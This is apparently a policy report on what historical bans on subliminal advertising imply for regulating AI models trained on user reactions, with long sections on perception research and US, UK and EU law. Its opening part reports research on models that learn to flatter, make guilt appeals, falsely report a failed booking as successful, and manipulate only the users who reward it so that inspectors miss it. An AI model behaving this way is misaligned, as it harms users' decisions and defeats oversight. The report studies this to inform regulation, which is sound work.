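# What Past Rules on Subliminal Advertising and Neuromarketing Imply for AI Trained to Persuade

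## Trained persuasion and the three kinds of rule

Since the 1950s, governments and industry bodies have made rules for influence that people do not notice. They banned subliminal messages, which are stimuli too brief, faint or well masked to perceive consciously. They restricted neuromarketing, the use of brain or bodily measurements to predict or improve the effect of marketing. They punished dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. In the cases that prompted these rules, somebody had typically chosen the technique. AI models that companies train on human reactions raise a different problem, because they can learn to influence people in ways that nobody chose.

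In a hypothetical case, a user tells a companion chatbot, an AI product that offers friendship or romance in conversation, that it is time to go. The chatbot replies that it will be lonely and asks whether the user really has to leave already. No designer wrote or requested such a reply. The company trained the model to keep conversations going, and because reproachful replies kept users typing a little longer than plain goodbyes did, training made them more common. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports guilt appeals and similar tactics on five of the six apps audited, but leaves open whether training, developers' instructions or something else produces them.

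### How a reaction becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Its developers then adjust it towards the answers they want. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model on good answers written by people or other models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the developer scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats. In preference training, a common variant, the score reflects which answers people prefer in comparisons, or which ones a model predicts they would prefer.

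Scores can reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other things. This report uses **training signal** to mean a measured human reaction that training increases, such as a rating, a click or time spent. OpenAI used such a signal in April 2025, when it added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores for an update of its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main score that limited flattery, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward flattery.

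A check on whether code runs is not a training signal in this sense, because it measures no human reaction. A popularity test between finished models does measure human reactions, but it helps managers choose a model rather than adjusting one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that one version of the April update became the favourite in such tests because users returned more often. Choosing models by return visits pushes in the same direction as training on them, and a rule confined to training signals would miss it.

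In the goodbye case, training can produce guilt appeals without a theory of how guilt works. The model writes varied replies to many goodbyes, and by chance some are more plaintive than others. Users who receive the plaintive ones send a few more messages. The update makes similar replies more likely, so the next round contains more of them, including some that are even more plaintive. The update uses texts and numbers, and nobody has to label any of the texts as a guilt appeal.

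Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this mechanism with simulated users who gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model already had safety training and the method found new behaviour only through random variation. Tests with simulated users cannot show how often this happens in products, but real conversations do contain messages that such training could reinforce. In the chat logs that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines, a message of romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and attached users may simply talk longer, but a company that trained on conversation length would still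 reward such messages.

### Persuasion, manipulation and implicit response

**Persuasion** is influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way. An assistant that recommends exercise because it is good for the heart is persuading its user. A robber who threatens someone with a knife is coercing them, because the threat leaves the victim no acceptable alternative.

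**Manipulation** is persuasion that exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement. It plays on users' worries about their bodies and withholds the risks of excessive exercise, and users injure themselves. A doctor who frightens a patient with an accurate account of a scan is not manipulating them, because the fear is relevant to the decision. Many exchanges are harder to classify, such as El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a human fitness coach who cites sound evidence about health and also shames the client's body.

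Definitions of manipulation differ over whether it must be intended, as well as whether it must be hidden. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) says it involves "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. The paper builds on a framework by El-Sayed and colleagues, but their definition leaves out that word and covers any output likely to convince people by the means it describes. Under the earlier definition, the reproachful goodbye can count as manipulation without anyone first having to explain what it would mean for a model to do something deliberately, as the later definition requires. The earlier definition is therefore more useful for trained models.

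An **implicit response** is a reaction that affects a person's choice without the person noticing it or being able to report its cause. Gabriel and colleagues mention German motorways where painted lines grow closer together ahead of dangerous stretches. Drivers feel that they are speeding up and slow down, perhaps without ever having thought about the lines. A chatbot user who stays out of guilt, and knows it, has not shown an implicit response, even if staying goes against the user's better judgement. Awareness comes in degrees, since people can know that something is influencing them without knowing how. The same reproachful goodbye may produce an implicit response in one user and conscious irritation in another.

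**Trained persuasion** is influence on beliefs or choices that a model acquires because training rewarded human reactions, whether or not anyone intended it. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant's tool returned an error, and users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip by mentioning the weather. In one condition of their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues instead instructed a model to use particular manipulative tactics towards a covert goal. This might influence a user just as strongly, but it is not trained persuasion, because it came from instructions rather than training. An investigator could also read those instructions.

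Trained persuasion, as defined here, is not necessarily harmful. A tutoring model that learns from students' ratings to explain fractions more clearly has also acquired influence through training. Any rule for trained persuasion therefore has to distinguish the tutor from the chatbot that discourages users from leaving.

### Three kinds of rule

Advertising has the longest history of this sort of line-drawing. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging when influence is unethical, cites advertising rules as one model for governing algorithms, including laws against outright deception and bans on gambling or alcohol advertisements during children's programmes. Rules on unnoticed influence fall into three broad kinds, which a single advertisement can illustrate. Suppose a cinema flashes the words "drink cola" during a film, too briefly for anyone to see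 them consciously, much as the market researcher James Vicary once claimed to have done.

A **bright-line ban** forbids a named technique without requiring proof of effect or harm in each case. To enforce one against the cinema, a regulator has to show that the words were in the film and were too brief to see. Inspecting the film frame by frame settles the first point, and a time limit written into the rule can settle the second. Enforcement takes little work once somebody has the film. However, because the ban names a specific technique, it may no longer apply if the cinema lengthens the flash until a few viewers notice it, or replaces it with a faint sound. A ban can also cover a technique that barely works. Gabriel and colleagues cite an analysis of multiple studies in which the influence of subliminal stimuli was minimal and not statistically significant.

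A **disclosure rule** allows an influence if somebody tells people about it. The cinema could keep its flashed words if it put up a notice in the foyer. A regulator would have to prove only that the duty applied and that the notice was missing or unclear, which one visit might establish. Much of the remaining work falls to the audience, who have to read the notice, understand it and act on it. The rule can fail even when the cinema obeys it, because a viewer who has read the notice still cannot see the words. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues separate secrecy of intent from secrecy of means, using the example of a social media feed. Users may know that the feed is meant to hold their attention but not know which strategies it uses.

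Exemptions can narrow a disclosure rule further. Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) quotes, requires whoever deploys an AI system to disclose that its text is artificial if the text informs the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Even where the duty applies, it does not tell readers what reactions the developer trained the model to produce in them.

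An **effects-based standard** judges a practice by what it does, or is likely to do, to people's decisions or welfare. The regulator has to show that the flash led people to buy cola, or probably would. That requires a comparison with a similar audience that watched the film without the flash, and experts to debate the result. This is usually the most expensive of the three kinds to enforce, but it covers techniques that no lawmaker has thought of, because the flash, the faint sound and the reproachful goodbye all face the same test. It fails when an effect is real but too small or too scattered to prove. If the flash sold no cola and was never likely to, the cinema has not broken the rule, even if it hid the flash from its audience.

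The EU's version of this test is **material distortion**, meaning that a practice appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to make a different one. Article 5 of the AI Act applies this test to a list of techniques. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques only where they materially distort behaviour, or aim to, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Buying an unwanted bottle of cola would hardly count as significant harm. The article names techniques, as a bright-line ban would, but these conditions make it largely an effects-based standard.

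A rule that targets techniques would catch different AI models from one that targets effects. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. An inspector who counted tactics could therefore flag a model that influences few people and pass one that influences many.

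### Four questions for every rule

Four questions help decide whether a rule of any kind can carry over to trained models: whether a lawmaker can define the practice, whether an inspector can detect it, who must prove what, and whether the rule still works when nobody chose the technique.

A flashed advertisement can easily be defined by its duration in milliseconds. Whether a chatbot's reply breaks a rule depends much more on context. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, includes a check for tactics that prolong conversations or encourage return visits. It treats "I was waiting for you" as guilt language unless the user explicitly asked for a companion persona. A legal definition that allows for such context gives up some of the certainty that makes a bright-line ban easy to apply.

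Subliminal messages were also easier to detect in the cinema, because every viewer was shown the same frame and the film preserved it. A chatbot writes its replies in private conversations, which are far too numerous for people to review. It may also treat some users differently from others. Some of the models that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly only towards the minority of simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour, so an inspector posing as an ordinary customer would have seen nothing wrong.

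A legislature can leave the burden of proof with the regulator or require a company to show that its product is acceptable. This choice matters more for AI than for cinema advertising because the AI company holds the conversation logs and training records. However, the company may not understand the evidence it holds. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good and its user tests were positive, but it had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

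The last question is the hardest for older rules. Somebody has to splice a frame into a film, so an investigator can look for the order or the invoice. With trained persuasion, the documents may instead show instructions not to deceive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In most of their tests, misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content increased, even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The word "purposefully" in Article 5 suggests that the rule depends on purpose, but in such a case there is no obvious purpose to deceive.

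One response is to redefine intent so that it fits a machine. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a proposal under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. That would separate a systematic pattern from a chance remark, though a regulator would still have to demonstrate the pattern. Another response is to look at the people who built the system. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues report that most machine ethicists and policymakers place moral responsibility on designers or deployers. Those people can often foresee the general problem. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a system able to influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, because its rewards tend to depend on what people do. In the goodbye case, nobody at the company chose guilt as a tactic, but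 a regulator can ask for the records of the company's decision to reward longer conversations.

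## What subliminal messages are and what they can do

A cinema can sell more cola by flashing "drink cola" at its audience too briefly to notice only if words that nobody consciously sees can still change what people do. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since the nineteenth century, and their conclusions depend partly on how they define "not seeing".

### Two thresholds of perception

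A threshold of perception is the level at which a stimulus becomes strong enough for someone to detect it. This level varies because, as Vokey explains in *Subliminal Messages*, how much evidence people want before they say they saw something depends on the task, the background noise and the consequences of being wrong. Researchers therefore use two thresholds, which they measure differently.

Below the **subjective threshold**, people say they saw nothing and are only guessing. Below the **objective threshold**, which is lower, their guesses are also no better than chance. Suppose an experimenter flashes a word a hundred times, each time either "cola" or "milk", and a volunteer has to pick which one it was. If the volunteer picks correctly 70 times but insists on having seen nothing, the flashes were below the subjective threshold and above the objective one. If the score is close to 50,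 the flashes were below both.

Between the two thresholds, people seem to take in information they cannot report. In 1884 Peirce and Jastrow tested themselves on tiny differences in pressure on their fingertips, and did better than chance even when convinced they were guessing. Sidis got a similar result in 1898 with people who viewed printed characters from so far away that they saw only a blur. Cautious volunteers complicate such findings, because they may say they are guessing whenever they are not quite certain. Below the objective threshold, Vokey finds no compelling evidence that a stimulus has any effect.

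Researchers usually keep an image below a threshold by showing it briefly and **masking** it, which means putting another image in the same place immediately before or afterwards so that the viewer cannot identify the original. A message can also be faint instead of brief. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note from the early 1980s, describes a 1958 test in which two Indiana University researchers, De Fleur and Petranoff, superimposed the low-contrast words "watch Frank Edwards" on a local television station's nightly film.

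**Priming** means that exposure to one stimulus, the prime, changes how a person responds to a later one. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, showed participants a company's logo for 17 milliseconds between masks of random dots. Participants then saw a string of letters and had to decide whether it was a word. When the logo came a third of a second before the letters, they recognised a brand name such as "McDonald's" about 55 milliseconds faster if the logo matched the name than if it belonged to another company. When the gap was five seconds, the advantage was about 25 milliseconds. The logos were close to the threshold of awareness, so some participants may have glimpsed parts of them. The experiment also measured only how fast people recognise a name, which is weak evidence of whether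 they will buy the product.

### Vicary's cinema test

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary told a press conference in New York that hidden messages could sell snacks. His new company, Subliminal Projection, had reportedly fitted a device to a New Jersey cinema's projector and flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" about every five seconds for six weeks. The Wall Street Journal's report, quoted by Fairleigh Dickinson University, put the audience at 45,699 people and the rise in sales at 57.7% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola. Two months later the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) gave the popcorn figure as 57.5% and reported that the company had used flashes of 1/3,000th of a second at a demonstration in New York. Later accounts are less reliable. Vokey dates the test to 1956, and B&T attributes the larger increase to Coca-Cola.

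The announcement caused alarm and led to bans in several countries, but nobody outside the company could check it. According to Vokey, the closest thing to a published study was a summary for a high-school magazine. Scientific American's *Don’t Blame Psychologists (Do) for Subliminal Advertising* (1958) reported that three psychologists at the University of Michigan considered the test vague and uncontrolled. Popcorn sales also depend on the film, the weather and the size of the crowd, so without similar screenings that left out the flashes, even a real rise in sales would not have shown that the messages caused it.

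Vicary claimed less than many people feared. He told Broadcasting Telecasting that the messages could reach only viewers who were psychologically receptive. In January 1958 he demonstrated the process in Washington to members of Congress and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. According to Motion Picture Daily (1958), he proposed that broadcasters announce its use before and after the programme and show viewers the message openly beforehand.

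No observer at that demonstration saw a flash, although the magazine reported that each one lasted a twentieth of a second. This seems to conflict with Messaris (2013), who says in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* that viewers notice a single inserted frame, which lasts a twenty-fourth of a second in an ordinary film, even if they cannot always read it. If both accounts are right, whether a message is subliminal depends on its brightness and the picture around it as well as its duration. A flash of 1/3,000th of a second is so far below the objective threshold on Vokey's account that even a well-run cinema test should have found no effect.

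An independent research company later ran a controlled test of Vicary's machine and found no increase in sales of either product. In a 1962 interview with the trade paper Advertising Age, Vicary said that his company had done only the research it needed to file a patent, and that its data were "too small to be meaningful". He also called the invention a "gimmick", according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*. Vokey treats the interview as an admission that Vicary had made up the whole study. Vicary did not quite admit that in the remarks quoted here, and B&T reports that the cinema's manager said the experiment had no impact, which implies that some sort of test took place. Either way, the sales figures are not evidence of anything, yet *Subliminal Priming*, a 2018 review of scientific research, presents them as the results of an experiment.

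### Tests on television and on tape

In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation tried the technique on a national audience. It hid an instruction to telephone in *Close-Up*, a popular Sunday-night programme, and flashed it 352 times. Calls did not increase. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, roughly 500 wrote in by Vokey's count, though The Straight Dope puts the number in the thousands. In Vokey's account, none guessed correctly, and almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn.

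Advertising professionals guessed no better. Television Digest (1958) reports that some 300 broadcasters and advertising people at a San Francisco demonstration watched a film containing a repeated hidden message for Coca-Cola. When asked what product it had advertised, they most often named Chrysler and Wrigley's gum, and nobody named Coca-Cola. Wrong guesses do not rule out an influence, since the message is supposed to work without awareness. The Canadian test is stronger evidence because it counted telephone calls as well as guesses.

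It is also hard to keep a televised message subliminal for every viewer. The BBC broadcast a very brief four-word news item and asked viewers to identify it. Of the 430 people who replied, 150 claimed to have perceived it and 20 got it right, according to *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*. Viewers differ in eyesight, attention, screens and lighting, so some may be able to read a message that others can't see.

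Researchers have used subliminal self-help tapes to separate the effect of a hidden message from the effect of believing in it. The tapes play music or other sounds over messages that listeners cannot hear. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* describes a 1991 experiment in which Greenwald and colleagues had 237 people use tapes for memory or self-esteem for five weeks. The researchers swapped the labels on some tapes, so a person who thought they were working on their memory might have been playing messages about self-esteem. The messages had no effect, yet many listeners believed that they had improved. Like the hungry viewers in Canada, they reported an effect that the hidden message did not have, so complaints and testimonials are poor evidence of what a subliminal message does.

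In 1996 Trappey statistically combined the results of many advertising experiments in a meta-analysis and found that subliminal advertising had no significant effect on what consumers chose.

### Brand names and thirsty people

Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, reopened the question by testing Vicary's hint that a hidden message might work on people who already want what it advertises. They flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each, while participants did a visual task on a computer. A control group received the scrambled letters "Npeic Tol" instead. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The brand name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. The pattern appeared again in a second experiment, in which the researchers made half of the participants thirsty with a salty sweet.

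Some people can detect a word shown for only 23 milliseconds, and Karremans and colleagues had checked visibility on a separate group. *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* (Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues, 2009) addressed both weaknesses. The researchers invented two logos for dextrose tablets, which German students take to help them concentrate, and hid one in a computer game, in 10-millisecond flashes each followed by a mask. During breaks, the players could eat tablets from two bowls, one under each logo. The more tired the players said they were, the more they favoured the flashed brand (a correlation of 0.34 among the 61 people analysed). When each player was tested afterwards, the players as a group could not tell the two logos apart at that speed.

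This is the most careful experiment to show an effect for a brand, but its conditions were unusually favourable to the hidden message. The game flashed the logo nearly a hundred times in its four main rounds, neither brand was familiar, and the tablets were free and within arm's reach. The researchers also measured tiredness instead of assigning it at random, so something else about the tired players could explain part of the result.

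Later attempts have found small effects or none. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, a 2015 online experiment, found that 140 people wanted a Red Bull somewhat more after flashes of the brand name than after flashes of a scrambled version. The correlation was 0.19, so the flashes accounted for less than 4% of the variation in people's answers. Because participants used their own computers, the researchers could not control how long each flash lasted. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* describes two laboratory experiments presented in 2024. The first, with 230 people, found some hints of an effect. The second made all 146 participants as thirsty as possible, which should have brought the effect out clearly, but found none.

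A general problem with priming research may explain this pattern. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that many classic studies of priming and behaviour had too few participants to detect effects of a realistic size. Such studies produce a significant result mostly when chance exaggerates the effect. If journals favour significant results, they publish these exaggerated effects, which larger studies then fail to reproduce.

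The evidence on subliminally shown faces is somewhat more consistent. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) found that subliminal smiles made thirsty people pour and drink more of a beverage, while frowns had the opposite effect. Participants reported no change in how they felt, which makes this a good example of an implicit response. *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, a 2018 follow-up, again found that people drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, especially if they were thirsty. Both experiments measured how much people drank, so they do not show that a hidden message can make people switch brands.

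A warning may weaken the influence of subliminal advertisements. *Warning* (Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues, 2013) examined whether people can shield themselves from these advertisements once they know about them. The British Psychological Society takes the results to suggest that people may be relatively safe when they are cautious, for example during an expensive purchase. But it notes that the link between the warning and the decision was obvious in the experiment, and that in everyday life it often would not be.

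### How large the effects are and how long they last

The best-established effects of subliminal stimuli are changes of tens of milliseconds in how fast people recognise related words and images. Any effect on brand choice is small, seems limited to people who already want that kind of product, and may not exist. Smith and Rogers compared hidden and detectable messages in television commercials and found that the hidden ones had about a tenth of the effect. Fairleigh Dickinson University quotes Norman Dixon, a leading researcher on subliminal perception, as finding not a "shred of valid published evidence" that it could be used for brainwashing or mind control.

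Most effects are also brief. Muscarella and colleagues note that in several studies effects faded within a few hundred milliseconds, so their own result after five seconds was unusually long-lasting. They mention one experiment in which hidden words about studying affected students' effort for 25 minutes, but only when the researchers had paired those words with visible, positive ones. In the dextrose experiment, the players could eat the tablets within moments of the last flash. Bermeitinger and colleagues left open how long the effect lasts and whether it survives when people have to spend money or go out of their way to get the product. A cinema advertisement for something people buy the next day would need an effect that lasts until then and survives those obstacles.

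### Unnoticed stimuli and unnoticed influence

The hidden flashes and sounds described so far are all **unnoticed stimuli**. An **unnoticed influence** can come from something a person sees or hears clearly without realising how it affects a choice. People can see both the painted motorway lines and the chatbot's reproachful goodbye, but either can produce an implicit response.

Ordinary advertising depends heavily on this kind of influence. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* gives slogans such as "Pet Milk makes you happy" as examples. Viewers consciously hear the slogan but may not notice that repetition is linking the product with a feeling. The note accepts claims about hidden messages too readily, but this distinction is sound and does not depend on those claims.

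In *Popcorn in the Cinema*, Topolinski, Lindner and Freudenberg (2014) studied the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like something more because one has encountered it before, in cinema audiences. After watching openly shown commercials, people preferred the advertised brands to new ones. People who had eaten popcorn or chewed gum during the commercials showed no such preference, apparently because chewing interfered with the process that makes a brand name familiar. Few viewers would guess that chewing could affect whether a commercial works on them.

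Advertisers do not seem to gain much by hiding the stimulus. Messaris describes an experiment with a specially designed video game in which obvious product placement made a brand easier to remember than subtle placement did, without making it less appealing. In 1957, a critic wrote in Broadcasting Telecasting that ordinary advertising already reached people several thousand times a day, mostly in brief exposures that they rarely remembered or talked about. He found it odd that advertisers, who had long struggled to get these messages noticed, should now pay for equipment to keep people from noticing them.

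Visible cues of this kind are also far more common than hidden ones. Messaris's best guess is that nobody in the United States has been exposed to truly subliminal advertising since Vicary's time, because ordinary film and television cannot show an image briefly enough. Even if some people have been exposed, the number of hidden messages is tiny compared with the several thousand visible ones each person encounters per day.

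Some claims about visible cues are not well supported, however. Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued in *The unconscious consumer* (2005) that subtle features of a shop strongly influence what people buy without their awareness. They relied partly on research into how perception triggers behaviour, some of which has not held up. In the best-known experiment from that research, people who had worked with words about old age reportedly walked away more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) calculates that the 15 tests published by 2012 were compatible with anything from a slightly negative effect to a very large one. Later replications, with methods fixed in advance, largely failed.

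*In Visceral Control* (2025) reports that hungry people who had seen the colour orange tended to choose food-related products. Given the earlier failures in this area, a large study with a plan fixed in advance needs to confirm a result like this before anyone bases a rule on it. The evidence for mere exposure does not establish that colours or words about old age also influence people, or that a particular chatbot reply influences its readers without their noticing.

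## The bans on subliminal messages in broadcasting and advertising

Politicians reacted to subliminal messages before anyone had properly tested them. By early November 1957, less than two months after Vicary's press conference, about 20 members of Congress had written to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) about the technique. Broadcasting Telecasting also reported that a few citizens had complained because they feared that someone would use it to "brainwash" Americans with foreign ideologies. Bans followed in the United States, Britain and the European Union. They differ in what they forbid, and American regulators have hardly ever applied theirs.

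### From a voluntary code to the FCC's notice

American broadcasters were the first to act. Their trade association circulated a memo on subliminal advertising on 6 November 1957, and in May 1958 it added a ban to its radio and television codes. The television code prohibited techniques that convey information to viewers below the threshold of normal awareness. According to *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, the association provided no means of enforcing the ban and never looked for violations. Two bills in the House of Representatives would have banned the technique and set penalties, but both died in committee.

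The FCC was slower to act. When Representative William Dawson asked for an immediate moratorium in 1957, the agency replied that a warning to broadcasters would be inappropriate and suggested that they proceed with "caution". Its chairman told members of Congress that the law forbade it to censor broadcasts, although it could consider a station's advertising when it reviewed programming at licence renewal. He also doubted that the FCC had complete jurisdiction. Yet that year, as *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* recounts, the agency gave a senator a list of powers it could use, including its general authority to regulate broadcasting in the public interest. As late as 1971 it allowed subliminal messages in entertainment programmes, because it read the law against unidentified sponsorship as applying only to commercials.

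A toy advertisement led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to change its position on subliminal messages. Before Christmas 1973, several television stations showed a commercial for the toy Husker-Du in which the words "Get it" were hidden. Complaints reached the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The Premium Corporation of America, which was behind the commercial, withdrew it and blamed an "exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house in Minneapolis.

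The FCC responded on 24 January 1974 with a public notice declaring subliminal techniques contrary to the public interest and to a broadcaster's obligations as a licence holder. "Whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive," it added. A public notice sets out an agency's policy but lacks the force of a regulation. The federal rulebook contained only a two-line entry, reproduced in FindLaw's *Subliminal perception*, that referred readers to this notice and a 1977 information bulletin.

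### Why the FCC did not require an effect

The FCC controls stations through their licences, which oblige them to serve the public interest, so it could act without a specific law on subliminal messages. This also made the station's conduct the offence, so the agency would not have to show that any child had asked for the toy. The FCC gives the same reason in a later manual for the public, which describes subliminal material as "designed to be deceptive" whether or not it is effective.

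In 1974, banning subliminal messages without requiring proof that they worked was a sensible way to avoid a scientific dispute, because nobody had reliable evidence that they affected sales. A rule that required such proof would have been almost impossible to enforce.

"Deceptive" is an odd word for the Husker-Du message, however, because "Get it" makes no false claim about the toy. The deception must lie in hiding the message, so that viewers believe they have seen the whole advertisement when they have not. The FCC's sponsorship rules follow similar reasoning. Stations must disclose who has paid for material because, in the words of the FCC manual, "members of the public should know who is trying to persuade them". Viewers cannot know who is behind a message if they cannot perceive it.

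The label "deceptive" also matters for freedom of speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects commercial speech only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. If hidden messages are deceptive by nature, the government can ban them without first proving that they cause harm. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* takes this view and also argues that a subliminal message is not speech at all, because people cannot discuss or answer something they do not know they have received. This second argument may cover too much, since viewers do not usually answer a jingle or a background colour either, and few people would conclude that the government may ban those.

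The FCC's reasoning does not depend on whether subliminal messages work, but it does assume that whoever hides a message intends to deceive. That assumption is reasonable when somebody has to insert the words by hand. Even then, the regulator may have no authority over that person. In the Husker-Du case, the sponsor blamed a young man at the production house, but the FCC had authority only over the stations.

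The FTC can pursue sponsors, but it expected to have to prove more than the FCC. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* reports that an FTC lawyer said in 1981 that the agency would need evidence that someone had used the technique intentionally and that it had significantly affected commerce. A commercial could therefore break FCC policy as soon as a station showed it, yet fall outside the FTC's reach because it had produced no sales. The FTC's governing law also exempts broadcasters and advertising agencies from its penalties for false advertising, as long as they identify whoever commissioned the advertisement.

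### Brief images or any influence people miss

The 1958 code and the 1974 notice both concern stimuli that people cannot consciously perceive. The American rule on alcohol advertising, which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms proposed in 1980 and later adopted, is narrower still. It prohibits "subliminal or similar techniques" and defines them as attempts to convey a message through very brief images or sounds that people cannot perceive at a normal level of awareness.

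This definition is easy to apply to a flashed frame, but even before the Bureau proposed it, advertisers could instead keep faint words on the screen for an entire film, as was done with "watch Frank Edwards" in Indiana in 1958. A report for Senator Wendell Anderson, quoted in *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, claimed that the advertising industry had long considered this method more sophisticated, because slow playback reveals a brief flash but not a faint overlay. Read literally, the alcohol rule would not cover such words, because they are not shown briefly.

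British law takes a much wider approach. Ofcom's *Appendix 1* (2017) reproduces section 319 of the Communications Act 2003, which requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to set standards for television and radio. One objective of these standards is to prevent techniques that could convey a message to people, or otherwise affect their thinking, while they are not "aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". This wording does not mention images or duration. It covers programmes as well as advertisements, and broadcasters must follow the standards as a condition of their licences. The separate code for broadcast advertisements combines the two approaches, covering images of very brief duration and any other technique that is likely to influence consumers without their being fully aware of it.

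The rule's scope depends on what people must be "fully aware" of. If "what has occurred" means the stimulus, the rule covers little besides hidden words. If it means the influence, the rule could also cover slogans that work through repetition, such as "Pet Milk makes you happy". Taken literally, this second reading would outlaw film music and much ordinary advertising.

Another part of the same Act suggests that Parliament meant something closer to the first reading. Schedule 11A lets companies pay for their products to appear in programmes, although viewers may not realise how a car in a drama affects their opinion of the brand. One condition is that the placement must not convey a message "subliminally or surreptitiously", which would make little sense if every visible product with an unnoticed effect already broke the law. The word "fully" still has some use on the narrower reading, because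 it could cover Vicary's proposal to announce hidden messages before and after a programme. Viewers would then have known that a message existed but could not have seen it when it appeared.

The EU rules are the shortest. Article 10 of the Television without Frontiers Directive of 1989 barred subliminal techniques in television advertising. Article 9 of its successor, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, extends the ban to other commercial communications, such as sponsorship. Neither directive defines "subliminal techniques". *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) reports that the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act describe them as stimuli that may be too brief or subtle to notice. The guidelines are not binding, but they favour a narrow reading of the term.

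Without a definition, courts could stretch "subliminal" to cover the unnoticed influence of a stimulus that people do notice, as some American judges have done. In *Banzhaf v. FCC* (1968), a federal appeals court wrote of the "subliminal impact" of cigarette jingles that almost everyone could hear and many people knew by heart. In a later trademark case, a court used the word for the vague feeling that people have about a familiar brand of raincoat.

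| Rule | What it forbids | Does it cover a visible or audible cue whose influence people miss? |
|---|---|---|
| US broadcasters' code, 1958 | Conveying information below the threshold of normal awareness | No |
| FCC notice, 1974 | Subliminal techniques in broadcasting | No |
| US alcohol advertising rule | Very brief images or sounds that people cannot normally perceive | No |
| UK Communications Act 2003, section 319 | Influencing minds without people being "aware, or fully aware" | Possibly, on a wide reading |
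| UK broadcast advertising code | Very brief images, or other techniques that influence people who are not fully aware | Possibly, on a wide reading |
| EU directives, 1989 and today | "Subliminal techniques", left undefined | Probably not |

None of these rules requires a regulator to prove that a message changed anyone's behaviour, although the British advertising code does require a judgement about whether a technique is likely to influence people. Britain mostly deals with harm earlier, when Ofcom writes its standards and must consider how much harm or offence a type of material is likely to cause.

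### How regulators enforced the American ban

A ban on hidden messages is hard to enforce through complaints, because people complain only about what they notice or hear about. In 1962 an announcer on *To Tell the Truth*, a programme on the American network CBS, told a national audience that its credits contained subliminal messages. Viewers complained in large numbers, and so did the FCC. The network then said that the announcement had been a hoax.

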